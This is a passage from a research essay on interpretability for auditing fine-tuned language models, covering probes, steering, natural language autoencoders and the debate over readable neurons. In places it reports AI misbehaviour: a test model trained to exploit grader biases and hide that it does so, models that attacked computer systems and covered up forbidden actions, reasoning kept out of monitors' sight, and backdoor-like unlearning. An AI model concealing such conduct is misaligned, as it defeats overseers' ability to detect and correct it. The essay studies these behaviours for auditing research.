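- The number of fine-tunes and inputs, with results for smaller subsets, so that readers can see whether the captured share was still rising.
- The matched null and a null with scrambled labels, together with the size of the change that each intervention actually made to the activations. Directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes.
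- The detection rate for planted concepts at several strengths, at the same layers and with the same number of fine-tunes.
- Every variant tried, and which of them share a method, a layer or a set of questions.
- Side effects on written answers. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing.
- Negative, inconclusive and untestable cases, counted separately. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) sorts 141 hypotheses into about 70 that were decisively negative, 30 inconclusive and 40 at least weakly positive, of which fewer than 15 survived the strictest null. In the Pythia experiment, 191 of the 600 selected features had too few examples of their concept to test, and counting them as failures would have made the features look less meaningful than the evidence showed.

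## What repeated failure would mean for interpretability

If searches with high statistical power and strict controls kept failing, across many unrelated concepts and different methods, auditors would lose hope of getting a short list of directions that covers new fine-tunes. Their current tools would not be affected, because nobody has found such a list yet. Some uses of interpretability depend on finding one much more than others.

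### What would be lost

Auditors would most clearly lose a fixed checklist. Researchers could still collect a direction for each concept they came across, but as the collection grew, it would become less useful for detecting concepts it lacked. With 50 shared directions, an auditor could infer from a large remainder after projection that the model had learned something outside the list. But 4,096 independent directions span the whole activation space of a model of that width, so the remainder is zero whatever the model has learned.

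Developers would also find it harder to predict what a dataset will teach. With a short basis, they could try to estimate from the dataset how far training would move the model along each direction. Without one, they could first fine-tune a small model on the dataset. Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected had the same effect on other models, so a trial would often give a warning, but developers would still have to guess which behaviours to test for.

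How hard it is to remove a concept depends on which claim fails. If each concept has its own direction, unrelated to the others, removal is easier than it would be with a shared basis. Deleting one direction in a model of width 4,096 removes on average 0.02% of an unrelated vector's squared length, whereas deleting a shared direction weakens every concept that contains it. Removal would do much more damage if the one-direction claim failed too. Deleting a concept that needs 1,000 directions would remove on average about 24% of an unrelated vector's squared length.

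Attempts to remove knowledge by further training, known as unlearning, give another reason for caution. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the unlearning that generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor. An auditor who tested only the model's answers would wrongly conclude in those cases that the knowledge was gone.

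### Probes and steering vectors for single concepts

A probe is a classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations. Training it requires only labelled examples of that concept, so probes could still be used if every search for a shared basis failed. The best evidence on how well probes work with little data comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them answers GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept. The test set also contained misleading examples, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

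Simple methods were best at detecting concepts. One of the strongest built a probe by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAE directions were not competitive. The benchmark gave each concept its own direction and did not require the directions to be related. However, the concepts came from lists of SAE labels, so the models represented them before the experiment. An auditor would also have to suspect a learned concept before building a probe for it.

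Steering did less well on the same benchmark. A language model gave each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method that came close was ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced and which trains a single direction for detection and steering together.

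Trained shifts have since done better, though on other tests. The shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues, which trains one vector per layer, matched LoRA on 17 labelled tasks. Training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 2025 benchmark also included a vector trained by gradient descent, which fell short of fine-tuning. That vector acted at only one layer, and a judge scored it on long written answers rather than on whether short answers were correct. On the later benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, no steering method consistently beat a prompt. Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of the model's own neurons steer about as well as trained methods, although the neurons are usually worse detectors than trained classifiers.

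For auditing, detection matters more than the other result, because an auditor can prompt a model to write about a bridge but can't use a prompt to find out whether the model is representing that concept internally.

### Comparing a model with its base

Researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model without a basis or a suspected concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found readable traces of narrow fine-tuning in unrelated text this way, and Shone and Dunlap found the neurons behind several hidden behaviours. But the traces mostly disappeared when the training data included ordinary text, and an outside auditor may not have the right base model.

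The auditor still has to describe the difference in words. One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It uses a linear map for each layer, computed by averaging matrices of derivatives over many token positions. Noisy derivatives at some positions spoil the average. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic describes a version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Neither version requires learned concepts to occupy few dimensions.

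### Natural language autoencoders

A more ambitious tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the list of directions with written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study to work together as an NLA. The verbaliser receives a single activation from the original model and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone.

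The team trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor in two stages, because verbalisers without preparation wrote nonsense. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised passages of text. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, while the reconstructor learned to recover activations from the verbaliser's texts.

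The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. If the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If each reconstruction is at a squared distance of 0.1 from its activation, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Using the average as every reconstruction scores 0. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

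The two models could score highly by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the texts' ordinary meaning.

The score also doesn't detect when fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, which it often does. A reconstructor trained on the fine-tuned model can learn that vector as a constant, so the verbaliser gets no reward for describing it. An NLA trained on the base model and applied to both models wouldn't have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tunes of one model, although they did not study this carefully.

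In one auditing test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on invented research about 52 biases in the systems that grade language models, and then to exploit most of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The investigator succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned these were documented biases. It could do this with an NLA and no access to the training data, even though the NLA's own training text didn't contain the invented research. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

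The NLA did not, however, significantly raise the number of individual habits the investigator found. When the investigator could search only the pre-training text, which contained the invented research, searching was enough and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly looked there instead, and the NLA did raise its success rate. The output of an NLA trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model did not mention the grading system, so the choice of layer matters here as much as in a search for a subspace.

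NLAs have also helped explain what a model learned from a dataset. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts suggested that the model represented the user as really a Russian speaker, based on slight cues. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The NLA helped diagnose the problem after training, but a short basis might have revealed it beforehand.

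Many individual claims in the texts are false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, an NLA might produce text naming a source the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. One can also test a claim by editing it. When the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for a half-finished couplet, converted both versions to activations and steered the model with the difference, its rhyme changed about half the time.

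Compute is a further limit. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. Reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

These results don't favour either account of learned concepts. A few hundred words can specify an enormous number of different activations, which need not lie in any small subspace, so an NLA could work equally well whether learned concepts share a basis or have thousands of unrelated directions. An NLA would therefore be one of the more useful tools if the searches failed.

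### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed course over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

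Most of the reasons concern urgency. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted. Difficulty also played a part, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this translation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

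Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither team set out to test whether learned concepts share a basis, and a team can stop looking for something because other work is more pressing, so neither decision counts as a failed search for a shared subspace. The decisions show that laboratories expect useful results without a complete list of a model's parts. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and a short basis would be hardest to replace for that purpose.

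### The dispute over neurons

A learned concept could still be readable if it occupied hundreds of directions. Suppose that each new concept changes a different set of 300 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and that every neuron has an accurate description. The shifts from a hundred concepts would then span about a hundred dimensions, and the shared-subspace claim would be false. An auditor could still sort the neurons by how much they had changed, read the top 300 descriptions and notice that most of them concern apologies. Whether this is realistic depends on whether neurons can be described at all, which researchers debated in the autumn of 2026.

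For years, most of the field thought that individual neurons couldn't be interpreted. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, and superposition seemed to explain why. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. The last layer of one early image model had seemed hopelessly mixed, but ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Most of the mixing that looks arbitrary comes from neurons extending to related inputs, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

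For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

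The more technical evidence comes from Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and checked whether another model could use it:

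- To say whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- To simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- To write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds plausible, because a wrong description would fail them. The first test is fairly easy to pass, though, since random text seldom has much to do with a neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles.

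Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

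The result on facts bears most directly on the distributed-encoding view. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the fact was not stored in any one place, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. These facts came from pre-training, and nobody has yet shown the same for a broad set of concepts learned in fine-tuning. A suitable test would give an auditor the neurons that changed most in each fine-tune and their descriptions, then repeat this with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons. If the auditor identified the new behaviour just as often with shuffled descriptions, reading the neurons would not have helped.

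Older evidence, however, favors principal components over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an early image network. Cammarata could reply that early architectures are the ones with messy neurons.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply dated 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026) used the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. Across 23 open models, the typical share of neurons needed was larger than in the Goodfire experiment. In every family of models that were not mixtures of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number.

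| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model, which has 62 layers, still needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, almost as many as the 5,376 dimensions of its activations. inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that runs on every token, which the original experiment left untouched.

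The two sides are partly measuring different things. Cammarata's 90% is about whether each neuron has a clear meaning, which the reply doesn't test, although inneratom-ai plans to. The reply shows that a complete account of even one token would be very long. The relevant number for an auditor is instead how many neurons a fine-tune changes enough to matter, and it could be small even in a model that uses 286,000 neurons on every token. If that number is manageable and the descriptions of the neurons are good, interpretability doesn't need a low-dimensional subspace.

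### When a list of parts does not predict behaviour

On a more pessimistic reading, every part may have a good description, but the descriptions together may not predict what the model does. Hewitt's counterexamples are the clearest evidence for this, since different strengths of one vector produced different behaviours, and the sum of two vectors produced a behaviour different from that of either one. If a part's effect depends on its strength and on what else is active, a catalogue of parts is not enough to predict behaviour without rules for how their effects vary and combine.

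Interactions are harder to check in a large basis than in a small one because there are more combinations to test. Fifty directions form 1,225 pairs, and an investigator could test them all, but the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. Even if every direction in a large basis were readable, checking their interactions would remain much harder than in a small basis. Anthropic reports that studying transcripts with SAEs is already unwieldy, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording.

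A small rise in average error can also hide large errors on rare tokens. Suppose a model's error averages 2 nats per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. If deleting the weak activations made the correct token 22,000 times less likely at one position in a thousand, the error would rise by about 10 nats at those positions but by only 0.01 nats on average. A rare behaviour could therefore depend entirely on activations that seem dispensable in the sparsity test. In response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related concern in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*: interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, so it matters which prompts researchers test it on.

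NLAs avoid some of these difficulties because a verbaliser can in principle read information that no single direction carries. But they describe only what an activation contains, so they can't show how the model uses it. They may also miss information that a model can't put into words, such as a backdoor's trigger.

The pessimistic reading is plausible but not yet established. Hewitt's vectors came from a search for unusual behaviour, and the neuron that adds "John" shows that a part can keep the same effect in very different contexts. An experiment could measure how often each case occurs. Researchers would give one forecaster descriptions of the parts that fine-tuning changed, give another only the training data, and ask both how the model will respond to prompts unlike any in that data. If the descriptions didn't improve the forecasts, the parts would be readable but of little use for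 prediction.
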